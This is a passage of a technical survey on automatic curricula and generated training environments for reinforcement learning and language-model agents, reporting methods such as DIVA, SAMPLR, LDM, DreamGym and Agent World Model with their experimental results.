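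AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same distribution. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million led to better scores on the held-out tasks, especially for the larger of two networks. The smaller pool apparently limited what the agent learned, although the team ran each setting only once.

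But AdA failed at a few hand-designed tasks that people could solve. In one of them, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand even though it contains 10⁴⁰ tasks.

XLand is so large because its designers let a modest number of features combine freely. A curriculum can then find rare tasks among the combinations, but it can't add features the designers left out. XLand's objects are all rigid, so no choice of goals and layouts would teach an agent to tie a rope or pour water. DeepMind (2021) described the training process as potentially open-ended but limited by what the environment space and the agent's network can express.

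### Parameters that hide variety

A task may be almost impossible to find even if the task space can express it. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) studies spaces in which different settings usually produce nearly identical levels. In one of its grid worlds, 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, determine how far up or down the goal is. The program adds them and scales the sum to fit the grid. The sum can be anything from −24 to 24, but if the three values are equally likely, it lies between −12 and 12 in over 99% of random draws, so nearly all goals are in the middle half of the grid.

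Random draws therefore seldom give PLR a new kind of level. ACCEL's small edits help little because changing one of the 24 numbers hardly moves the goal. Both methods also spend time testing the agent on levels almost identical to earlier ones.

DIVA, a method proposed by Costales and Nikolaidis, searches for varied levels before training begins. A designer names a few features, such as a race track's total curvature, and supplies examples of the values these features take in the target tasks. DIVA divides the range of feature values into cells and keeps mutating levels to fill as many cells as possible. If random levels are far from the target values, it starts with a wider range and gradually moves that range towards the target values. The agent then trains on levels drawn from the cells in proportion to how common their values are in the target tasks. The search never runs the agent, so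 checking each candidate level takes little compute.

Costales and Nikolaidis compared DIVA with random levels, robust PLR and ACCEL in the grid world, a simulated chemistry game and car racing. They gave the two adaptive methods 2.4 to 4 times as many extra simulation steps as DIVA's search used. DIVA's agents still did better in all three environments, over five runs each. On Formula One circuits, they even outperformed an agent trained directly on the target distribution of tracks. The researchers suspect this is because DIVA produced fewer but sharper bends.

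DIVA had an advantage in the comparison because it received information about the target tasks that the other methods lacked, by default 100 sample values for each feature. In the grid world, the chosen features were the goal's two coordinates, which varied little across random levels. For the chemistry game and car racing, the researchers also had to adjust the choice of features by hand.

They had to construct the awkward parameter spaces themselves because researchers rarely release an environment without carefully designed parameters. This limits what the experiments show about real simulators. It also supports Lee and Chung's claim about prior knowledge, since the usual benchmarks already contain a good deal of it. The walker's stump height, for instance, is a convenient parameter because someone chose a number that directly changes how the walker has to move.

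### Curricula that mislead an agent about hidden facts

A curriculum deliberately makes some tasks more common in training than they will be in use. This is harmless if the agent can see what kind of task it faces. Otherwise, it has to rely on what was usually true in training, which the curriculum may have changed.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct with probability 0.7 and earns 3 when it is correct, while the banana is correct with probability 0.3 and earns 10. Always eating the apple therefore earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if a curriculum makes the apple correct on 80% of training levels, the averages in training become 2.4 for the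 apple and 2 for the banana. The agent then learns to eat the apple, even though the banana earns more on average in the real game.

In the experiment, robust PLR kept switching which fruit was usually correct, because this kept regret high. Its agents did worse than those trained on random levels. The researchers then let the curriculum choose only the rooms and sampled the correct fruit at its true rate. Agents trained this way learned to eat the banana and solved levels with more rooms.

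If hidden facts are drawn at their true rate, the agent can get too little practice with rare ones. Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a car on a road with patches of black ice, which the driver cannot see. If ice is rare, a car trained at the true rate hardly learns to handle it. If the curriculum adds a lot of ice, the car may learn to drive too slowly in good weather.

Their solution, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact state, then resamples whether there is ice, using the real probability of ice given everything the agent has observed so far. The agent learns from the reward and next state in this second simulator. It therefore visits unusual situations more often while still learning how likely ice is in each of them.

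The table shows average returns on Formula One circuits over ten runs. In normal conditions, about 6% of the track is icy on average.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with true ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

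SAMPLR matched the best alternative in normal conditions and beat all of them on icier tracks. Robust PLR came last in every row because it showed the car less ice than random levels did, not because it made the car too cautious. It probably showed less ice because returns, and therefore regret, are higher on dry tracks.

SAMPLR requires even more from the designer, who must know how common ice really is and have a simulator that can return to any state. Goal GAN avoids the problem because its agent always receives the goal as an input. A walker that can see stumps is also safe from a curriculum that adds more of them. But if the curriculum adds more ice, a walker that cannot sense friction could learn to shuffle across dry ground as if it were icy.

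### Fitting the ranges to a real robot

A parameter space may include the right features but give them the wrong values. A designer who does not know the friction of a real floor can choose a very wide range to be safe. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) explain why this often fails. They trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they varied the sizes and the rope widely, many simulated tasks were impossible because the peg was too large or the rope too short. A wide range can also make a policy too cautious, because the same movements have to work in very different conditions.

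Their method, SimOpt, uses data from the real robot to adjust the range. It describes the simulator's parameters ξ by a bell-shaped distribution p_φ, where φ contains its mean and spread, and searches for the φ that minimises

E[D(τ_ξ, τ_real)], with ξ drawn from p_φ.

Here τ_real is a recording of the policy on the real robot, τ_ξ is a recording of the same policy in a simulator with parameters ξ, and D measures the difference between them.

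SimOpt first trains a policy in simulation with the current distribution. It then runs this policy a few times on the real robot and many times in simulators with different parameters. It shifts the distribution towards the parameters that best reproduced the real runs, and repeats. Suppose the real peg swings 10 cm past the hole, while the simulated peg swings 2 cm past it on a stiff rope and 9 cm on a soft one. The next round of training will use softer ropes. SimOpt limits how far the distribution moves in each round, because the policy used for the comparison was trained on the old distribution.

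For the peg task, SimOpt needs only the arm's joint angles and the peg's position from the real robot, which does not have to measure its own reward. Chebotar and colleagues transferred policies for this task and for opening a drawer to two real robots, with few real trials. In a simulated version of the drawer task, starting with a narrow range of simulation parameters and adjusting it worked better than training on a very wide range.

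SimOpt tunes the simulator's parameter values, but the designer still has to choose which parameters it can tune. If the real rope stretches and the simulator has no parameter for stretching, SimOpt can only find the combination of other settings that best matches the rope's behavior. It also needs access to the real robot during training, so it cannot prepare the robot for a floor or a rope that nobody has tried yet.

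## Tasks imagined by a learned model

Lee and Chung's Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM) learns how rewards differ between training tasks, then blends these differences into new tasks. If an ant has practised walking north and east, a blend might reward it for walking north-east. LDM does not need control of the environment parameters or access to the test tasks.

### How LDM makes a task

LDM is a form of meta-reinforcement learning. Lee and Chung usually run 16 copies of the agent at once, all with the same policy network. In each round, 14 copies practise ordinary training tasks and two practise imaginary ones.

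To make an imaginary task, an encoder network compresses what each of the 14 copies has experienced so far into a vector of 5 to 32 numbers. The program then adds these vectors together with random weights. A decoder network, which has learned to predict the rewards of the training tasks from their vectors, turns the combined vector into a reward for each step, and the policy trains on this reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy never receives the vector, so it must use its own memory to infer the imaginary task from the rewards, as it will have to do with a real new task.

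The weight of training task i is

αᵢ = βdᵢ − (β − 1)/n,

where n is the number of tasks in the mixture and β is a constant. The numbers dᵢ are random draws that are never negative and add up to 1. With β = 1, the weights equal the draws, so the mixture lies between the training tasks. With a larger β, some weights can be negative or exceed 1.

Suppose there are three tasks, β is 2 and the draws are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The program doubles each draw and subtracts 1/3, which gives weights of 1.07, 0.07 and −0.13 that still add up to 1, apart from rounding. If the tasks were to run at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and the vectors recorded only the speed, the original draws would produce a task with a speed of 1.4. The new weights would produce a speed of 0.8, which is slower than any training task. In general, β multiplies the mixture's distance from the average of the training tasks.

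The published program draws separate weights for each number in the vector, so an imaginary task can take different features from different training tasks.

### Why the decoder needs dropout

Lee and Chung first tested LDM in a 7 × 7 grid world with a hidden goal. The goal can be on any of 18 squares in training and on any of 27 other squares in testing. The decoder predicts the reward from the task's vector and the square the agent moves to.

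None of the 27 test squares gives a reward during training, so the decoder can learn to predict no reward there, whatever the vector contains. Mixing vectors would then never produce a goal on a test square.

Dropout prevents this by randomly blanking out the decoder's other inputs, at a rate of 70% in the grid world and 50% in the robot experiments. The decoder then has to rely on the vector, and some mixtures give high rewards on test squares. Without dropout, LDM did only slightly better than RL², an established method that trains an agent with memory on the training tasks alone. A 90% rate made the decoder hard to train. Applying dropout to RL² made its training unstable, so dropout alone does not explain LDM's results.

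### Tests on separate tasks

In the grid world, the agent had four 30-step episodes to find the goal and return to it. LDM's agents reached an average of 19 of the 27 test goals over eight runs. They searched the training squares first, then the new ones, and headed straight for the goal from the second episode on. RL² did well on test goals early in training but got worse as it overfitted to the training goals. VariBAD, whose encoder and decoder LDM uses, failed on most test goals.

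The robot experiments also kept training and test tasks apart.

| Robot and task | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, walking direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Ant, distance to the goal | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1.75 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

An ant heading for a goal at a distance of 2.5 passes through points at 1.75, so it does visit them. But it never receives a reward for stopping there and never learns to stay.

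LDM earned higher returns on all three sets of test tasks than any other method restricted to the training tasks. Lee and Chung also trained "oracle" agents on both the training and test tasks, and variBAD's oracle did best on all three sets. The oracles are only a reference point, because they have learned from the test tasks where test goals can be. In the grid world, an oracle can check the test squares on its way to the outermost training squares, while LDM's agent has no reason to check them first.

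The number of imaginary tasks also mattered. With too few, the half-cheetah's performance on test speeds soon fell back to the level of RL². With five of the 16 copies on imaginary tasks, the agent struggled to learn the training tasks. Lee and Chung chose four for this robot.

### Between and beyond the training tasks

All the test tasks in the table lie between training tasks. To test LDM outside that range, Lee and Chung moved the outermost training goals inwards so that some test goals lay beyond them. The agent did best on goals between the training goals with β at 1 or 1.5. As β rose towards 2.5, its returns fell on those goals and improved on the outer ones. To choose β, a designer therefore has to guess whether the test tasks will lie between the training tasks or beyond them.

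This guess can be hard. The ant's goals, for example, surround the starting point, so the average of 14 goals usually lies close to the start, far from the test distance of 1.75. Lee and Chung used β = 2 here and 1 in the other main experiments. They justify this partly by the improvement in test returns, which suggests that the test tasks influenced the choice.

Tasks beyond the training range are also harder for other methods. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on recorded data did almost as well on new tasks that fell between their training tasks as on the training distribution. Their performance dropped more on new tasks outside the training range.

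LDM addresses part of Lee and Chung's objection, since its imaginary tasks can lie outside the training distribution. But these tasks differ from the training tasks only in their rewards. The agent still acts in a real training environment, where the program replaces the true reward with the decoder's prediction. The mixtures also depend on what the training tasks have in common. If every training task rewards walking in some direction, there is little reason to expect a mixture that rewards jumping. Lee and Chung suggest also training the decoder to predict the next state, which would make the tasks entirely imaginary.

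### Searching for the model's weakest task

*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) had already used learned dynamics to train policies for different rewards. Its method, AdMRL, trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. All tasks share these dynamics and differ only in the reward parameters ψ, such as a simulated ant's target velocity. Given a new ψ, AdMRL can train a policy entirely inside the learned model.

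AdMRL chooses the ψ for which this works worst. It measures

gap(ψ) = η(π*, ψ) − η(π̂, ψ),

where η is the return in the real environment, π* is the best policy for the task, and π̂ is the policy that does best in the learned model. The gap is a form of regret.

For each task, the program trains π̂ in the model. It then runs the policy in the real environment, corrects the model with the new data and continues training until the policy is nearly optimal. It uses the resulting policy as an estimate of π*. Finally, it changes ψ in the direction that increases the gap and starts again. Finding this direction is difficult because changing ψ also changes π̂. Lin and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, so the program does not have to retrain π̂ for every possible change.

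AdMRL used 400,000 or 800,000 steps in the real environment, compared with 80 million for MAML and 2.5 million for another standard method. It did better than both, even before collecting any data on the new task. However, it receives the new task's reward function, while the other two have to infer the task from experience.

A comparison with random task selection is more informative. Lin and colleagues trained ants on target velocities between −3 and 3 in each of two directions and tested them on the boundary of the range from −5 to 5. Over three runs, AdMRL's worst gap was much smaller than when the same method used randomly chosen tasks. Its model also predicted the ant's movements at these velocities more accurately, probably because the search had quickly moved to the fastest training tasks and so gave the model more data on fast movement.

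AdMRL assumes that the designer knows how ψ determines the reward. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable because people often write reward families by hand. They also doubt that an agent can be made robust to changes in an unknown family. LDM avoids the assumption by learning to represent the rewards, but it has no way to search for the most useful mixture.

### Task-Aware Virtual Training

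*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) extended LDM to changes in dynamics and found that LDM's vectors often fail to reflect how tasks are related. For example, if the vector for a speed of 2 does not lie between the vectors for speeds of 1 and 3, mixing those two vectors may not produce a task with a speed of 2.

Their method, TAVT, therefore defines a distance between two tasks:

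d(i, j) = average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + ηW(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

For the same state and action, the first term compares the rewards and the second, weighted by a constant η, compares the probabilities of the next states. Training makes the distance between two tasks' vectors match d. The vectors for the half-cheetah tasks then line up by target speed, including those for speeds it did not train on.

TAVT mixes the vectors with LDM's formula, but its decoder predicts both the reward and the next state. To keep the predictions realistic, TAVT requires the encoder to recover the mixed vector from the generated data and trains the decoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN. TAVT takes the states and actions from recorded experience, so no copy of the agent has to act in a real environment to practise an imaginary task.

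Errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate its future returns. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by combining 10% of the predicted next state with 90% of the recorded one. If the prediction is 1.2 and the recorded value is 1.0, the agent trains on 1.02. This worked better than using the full prediction, but the agent experiences only a tenth of the imagined change in dynamics.

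The TAVT experiments tested changed dynamics by multiplying the body mass of a simulated walker and a simulated hopper. The factors were below 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5 in training, and between 0.75 and 2.75 in testing. On the walker, TAVT came close to the performance of a version trained on all the masses, while LDM failed to adapt to the test masses.

Further tests used a robot arm that had to reach a point or push an object to it. The table gives average success rates over five runs on goals outside the training distribution. "Inner" goals lie within the outer limits of the training goals, and "outer" goals lie beyond them.

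| Test goals | LDM | Best other existing method | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, inner | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Reaching, outer | 79% | 82% | 99% |
| Pushing, inner | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Pushing, outer | 72% | 83% | 92% |

TAVT's advantage was largest on outer goals. On inner pushing goals, an agent with a more powerful memory network did equally well without imaginary tasks. Kim and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings, which may not suit these tests. The training and test tasks also always varied in the same feature, such as mass or goal position. TAVT can generate a task with a medium-weight walker after training on light and heavy ones, but these experiments do not show that it could generate a task on ice after training only on dry ground.

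### DreamGym: a language model as the environment

A language model's training text describes many situations that are absent from an agent's training tasks, so the model could in principle generate a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, uses a language model to simulate websites and households for agents that are themselves language models. Real websites are slow and hard to reset, and some actions on them cannot be undone.

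The DreamGym system represents each state as a short text, such as a list of the buttons and products on a page. When the agent acts, the simulator receives the task, the history of the episode and similar examples from a store of past experience. It generates written reasoning about what should happen, followed by the next state and a reward. In one example, the agent has to find the message attached to a software change made in April 2023. When it clicks on the number of changes, the simulator generates a fictional list of dated changes for it to search.

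The same model also generates new tasks. DreamGym lets the agent attempt each task several times and computes the variance of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, this equals p(1 − p), the learnability score. The model then writes variations of the highest-scoring tasks, and a fixed limit on the share of these variations preserves coverage of the original tasks. Removing the task generator lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 57.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. If the agent sometimes succeeds at a task, the task is possible in the simulator but may not be possible on the real site.

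The table shows success rates in the original environments for two language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text.

| Training | WebShop, Llama 8B | WebShop, Qwen 7B | ALFWorld, Llama 8B | ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | WebArena, Llama 8B | WebArena, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 79.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
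| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 68.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 82.4% | 9.7% | 11.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested three models, each with two algorithms. In ALFWorld, training only in DreamGym scored 2 to 9 percentage points lower than real training in all six cases. Adding 5,000 real steps to the DreamGym training gave better results than 80,000 real steps alone in nine of the twelve cases across WebShop and ALFWorld. The simulator therefore seems most useful as preparation for a shorter period of real training.

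The WebArena results call for more caution. The paper's text puts success above 30%, but its table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. Training in the real environment was also at a disadvantage because the researchers could run only four sessions at once, and WebArena's scoring program misjudged some attempts.

Agents trained in DreamGym on WebShop tasks did better in WebArena than agents trained to imitate recorded attempts there, and the same was true of agents trained on WebArena tasks and tested in WebShop. Performance dropped sharply when web agents moved to ALFWorld. DreamGym's agents need no real experience of their own, but its simulator must be trained on some. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 recorded episodes from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. At about ten steps per episode, that is tens of thousands of real steps for each environment.

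### How simulator errors enter training

Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much a policy improves in the real environment after an update in the simulator. It starts from the estimated improvement in the simulator and subtracts a penalty for the size of the update and a penalty for simulator errors. The second penalty is

2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²].

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and R_max is the highest possible reward. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the reward error contributes 0.1. The state error contributes more, 1.8, because errors in the next state affect everything that follows. The penalty is then 2 × (0.1 + 1.8) = 3.8, when the highest possible return is 10.

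The bound uses the worst error anywhere, so one badly simulated page can make it useless. Chen and colleagues say both errors can be very small in practice. But in their main check of the simulator's quality, another language model graded 100 episodes for qualities such as consistency, which does not measure either error.

Errors do more harm if the agent learns to exploit them. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that once predicted results replace real ones, training raises the predicted score, which can differ from the true one. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in WebShop with a different simulator from DreamGym's. After 120 updates, an agent trained in the simulator bought a product that met every requirement in 51.5% of tests, compared with 65.0% for one trained in the real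 program.

They then repeated the agents' simulated actions in the real program. The simulator had misjudged between 4.4% and 14.0% of attempts, depending on the agent. Most errors were false successes, purchases that the simulator accepted but the real program rejected. As the agent trained in the simulator, false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts between updates 30 and 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12.

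In GRPO, a simulator's error about one attempt can change the scores of other attempts, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In simplified form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts truly succeed. A failed attempt should get a score of −0.58, which discourages its actions. If the simulator marks one failure as a success, that attempt gets +1.29, and the score of the true successes falls from 1.73 to 1.29. If all eight attempts fail but the simulator marks them all as successes, every score is 0, as it would be without the errors.

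Combining simulated training with real training can correct for the simulator's errors. Mao and colleagues trained an agent in the real program for 30 updates, then used the real program for a random half of the tasks and the simulator for the rest. After 150 updates, the agent succeeded in 68.5% of tests, compared with 63.5% after real training alone and 56.5% after simulated training alone. Its success rate had been 52.5% at update 120, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Two other mixed schedules also finished ahead of real training alone, by 1 and 3.5 percentage points.

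### Environments beyond the recorded ones

DreamGym trains a separate simulator for each environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained one model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other software. The team then used the model to simulate an agent platform absent from its training data. They generated 4,000 environments from a small number of real episodes by varying the files, accounts and requests, and wrote a verifier for each task.

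Training in these environments raised an agent's scores on two outside benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general language model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on training the simulator for its role. This approach goes further than mixing known tasks because a person can describe a new environment in words without building it or exposing its parameters.

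However, the description has to be detailed. In tasks that required several software tools, training with the simulator alone changed the success rate on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate reached 36.1% when the simulator also received instructions that specified hidden facts, such as the contents of a database, and introduced problems such as incomplete results. The team had extracted these details from recordings of agents using real tools. The instructions changed both the accuracy and the difficulty of the simulation, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

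For web search, the team deliberately used invented facts. It generated 1,000 fictional settings, each with a consistent database, so the agent could not answer from memory and was less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one. On a test that required collecting information from the real web, the agent's score for correct and complete table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a real search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps.

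The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent trained on it learned to open more pages, while the agent trained on real search learned to open fewer. The real-search agent's lower score may therefore reflect easier practice tasks as well as the difference between real and simulated search. A language model can also write an environment as a program, so that code rather than the model's predictions determines what happens after each action.

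## Environments written as code by language models

When a language model writes environments as code, the possible tasks include everything the underlying software can run, not only those defined by a fixed list of parameters. The model can make the ground icy, for instance, by adding a few lines to the simulator. The designer doesn't have to expose any parameters, but someone still has to supply the software, such as a physics engine or a database.

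OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, 2024) keeps an archive of earlier tasks, as does POET, which Clune also worked on. In OMNI-EPIC, however, a language model proposes each new task in words and then writes Python code for the environment and reward. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones, whereas POET measured this difference with a formula. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) object in *COvolve* that OMNI-EPIC generates environments without doing much to make agents robust.

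Several newer systems use environments written as code by language models to train language models to work with software. When a language model simulates the software instead, as in DreamGym, it may treat an order as active after the agent has cancelled it. A program updates the order's record, and every later query returns the new value. It is also much cheaper to run than a language model. But a bug in the program affects every attempt in the same way.

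### From a scenario to a working application

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model (AWM), a system that produced 1,000 small applications and 10,000 tasks. People supplied little more than the names of 100 popular websites, and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

AWM first expands the list of names into descriptions of applications, such as a pet supplies shop or a clinic's appointment system. It rejects applications where users mostly read, such as news sites, because the tasks should change stored records. It also removes descriptions too similar to earlier ones and limits the number in each category.

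GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each application, before the application exists. The tasks serve as its requirements, as in ordinary software development. Each task contains concrete details such as a product number, assumes that the user has logged in, and can be done without clicking on a screen.

The tasks determine the database. If one task is to cancel an order, the database needs an orders table with a status column. GPT-5 also fills the tables with records that make every task possible. For example, a task that updates a product's stock needs a product that is in stock. The average application has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

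GPT-5 next creates the tools, the functions through which the agent reads and changes the records. It writes a specification of all the tools before writing the code, because writing the code directly often produced inconsistent tools. An average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The agent calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software, and cannot edit the database directly.

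Finally, GPT-5 writes a verifier for each task, a program that compares the database before and after the attempt and reports the relevant changes. During training, GPT-5 also judges each attempt using this report and the agent's actions. The reward is 1 if the agent completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it, and 0 otherwise. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

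Two of the paper's examples show why AWM combines a program with a judge. In one, the agent had to create a routine. The database looked the same before and after, so a strict program would have recorded a failure, but the agent's actions showed that it had succeeded. In the other, a misleading error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate instead of the original. Every later tool call succeeded, so a judge given only the actions could have wrongly recorded a success, but the program's report showed that the original event had not changed.

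AWM runs each component as soon as GPT-5 has written it and returns any error messages for correction, up to five times. The databases, sample records and application code passed in 87% to 88% of cases. The system allows errors in up to 10% of the tables and records, but the application must start and list its tools. These checks miss code that runs but does the wrong thing. Generating 100 environments cost about $57.

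### Three outside benchmarks

Wang and colleagues had enough computing power to train agents in only 526 of the 1,000 environments, on 3,315 tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 language models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each update, the agent attempted each of 64 tasks 16 times, so 1,024 copies of the applications ran at once.

They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that AWM had not generated. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. τ²-bench consists of customer service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. MCP-Universe uses real services, such as maps and financial data.

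The table compares the overall scores, in percent, of AWM with those of the untrained models and two other kinds of training. In "simulated" training, agents practised the same tasks with the same tools, but GPT-5 predicted the tools' responses. EnvScaler is a competing system with 191 programmed environments written to fit existing sets of tasks. It has no 14-billion-parameter version.

| Model | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
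|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Simulated | 55.5 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| 4B | EnvScaler | 54.1 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| 4B | AWM | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B | None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B | Simulated | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| 8B | EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 8B | AWM | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | None | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B | Simulated | 67.7 | 31.4 | 10.6 |
| 14B | AWM | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

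AWM improved every model on every benchmark and always beat simulated training. EnvScaler did better than AWM on τ²-bench, but Wang and colleagues suggest that its starting tasks may overlap with that benchmark.

The gains on MCP-Universe are small in absolute terms. The percentages for its five categories imply a total of 179 tasks, so the smallest model went from 11 solved tasks to 12, the mid-sized one from 12 to 20, and the largest from 15 to 22.

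On BFCLv3, most of the improvement came from easy problems. The 8B model's score rose from 53.6% to 80.3% on problems that need the fewest function calls, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on those that need the most. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test's format, since Wang and colleagues adapted all three benchmarks to the two general commands that AWM's agents had used in training, one to list the tools and one to call them. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because simulated training used the same tools and hardly changed the BFCLv3 scores of the two smaller models.

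These gains also depended on the training method. AWM normally shows the agent only the start of an episode and the three most recent turns. When the researchers trained and tested the 4B model with full histories instead, it scored 55.4%, 15.9% and 6.2%, almost the same as without any training. The scores were similar, at 55.7%, 14.9% and 6.2%, when the reward came from the verifier program without the judge. The result of comparing two sets of environments can therefore depend on details of the training method that have little to do with the environments.

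### Making terminal tasks harder

AWM finishes its environments before training starts, so they can't become harder as the agent improves. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing environments and repeatedly rewrites them. Its agents work on a computer by typing commands. Each environment has a written instruction, files and software, and tests that check whether the agent succeeded.

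The method describes the expected solution as a sequence of situations, each paired with the skill it requires. A hypothetical pair is a damaged log file and the skill of recovering the dates from it. A language model can make the task harder by adding pairs or by replacing a situation or skill with a less common one. Another model then changes the instruction, files and tests to match the new sequence.

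This follows from a formula for the difficulty of a solution with L steps:

D = Σₜ [−log p(σₜ₋₁) − log p(κₜ | σₜ₋₁)], summed from t = 1 to L.

Here p(σ) is how common a situation is for the given goal, and p(κ | σ) is how common the required skill is in that situation. With natural logarithms, a step where both probabilities are 0.5 adds 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 to the difficulty. A step where the situation has a probability of 0.1 and the skill 0.2 adds 2.3 + 1.6 = 3.9.

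The probabilities refer to broad knowledge of the world, not to a particular agent. Fan and colleagues propose estimating them by searching the web. They argue that environments built around one agent's failures provide little to learn from once those failures become rare. To check the difficulty, they had three strong models attempt the rewritten environments eight times each. At the default setting, all three models' success rates fell to zero over 15 rounds of rewriting.

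The agent's performance affects the order of training, though not how the environments are rewritten. The agent starts with the earliest version of each environment and moves on after it succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. In the first 50 updates, this order left more tasks that the agent solved only some of the time than a random order did. These are the only tasks GRPO can learn from.

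Fan and colleagues trained two Qwen3.6 models for 200 updates and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark of command-line tasks. The models reached 71.5% and 64.9%, gains of 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. They reached 62.9% and 55.1% with environments designed around the agent's failures, and 60.0% and 52.8% with several existing environments merged into one.

The researchers tested on the benchmark every ten updates and reported the best result for each of the six figures, so all six are probably somewhat too high. The lead over the other two methods is more reliable because the researchers chose every result in the same way, but they also built both of those methods.

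### Adversarial programs

In COvolve, a language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the environments and the policies as Python code, so the system doesn't use reinforcement learning to train the policies. In each round, the model writes several variations of the latest environment, and the system keeps the one on which the current policies succeed least often. The model then writes several new policies for this environment, and the system keeps the best.

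A new policy may fail on older environments, so COvolve stores all of the policies and chooses one at random at the start of each episode. If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, it chooses the probabilities pᵢ that maximise the worst average success rate:

maxₚ minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 100% of attempts in one maze and 20% in another, while policy B succeeds in 40% and 100% in the same two mazes. Using A in 43% of episodes and B in 57% gives a success rate of about 66% in both mazes. The lowest success rate in either maze would be 20% with A alone and 40% with B alone.

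COvolve's generator is a minimax adversary, and such adversaries learn to make mazes unsolvable by walling off the goal. Sygkounas and colleagues use handwritten functions to rule out infeasible environments, and acknowledge that the language model would otherwise produce some. Generating environments as code therefore still requires a designer who knows what makes a maze or a road solvable.

COvolve tested its policies on three standard grid worlds and on a driving-simulator town not used in training. In the grid worlds, the mixture and the latest policy alone both succeeded in every attempt. In the town, the mixture succeeded in 71% of attempts, the latest policy in 62%, and a mixture with equal probabilities in 13%. These are averages over only two runs. The grid worlds were also much simpler than the mazes COvolve generated, so they were a weak test of generalisation.

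### Three-dimensional worlds

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) builds cities and other scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. A language model writes code that places objects, and a program checks whether they collide, float or lie outside the scene. Another model compares screenshots with the written request. In one maze, the program found five collisions and the second model reported no clear path, so the system removed some of the containers that formed the walls.

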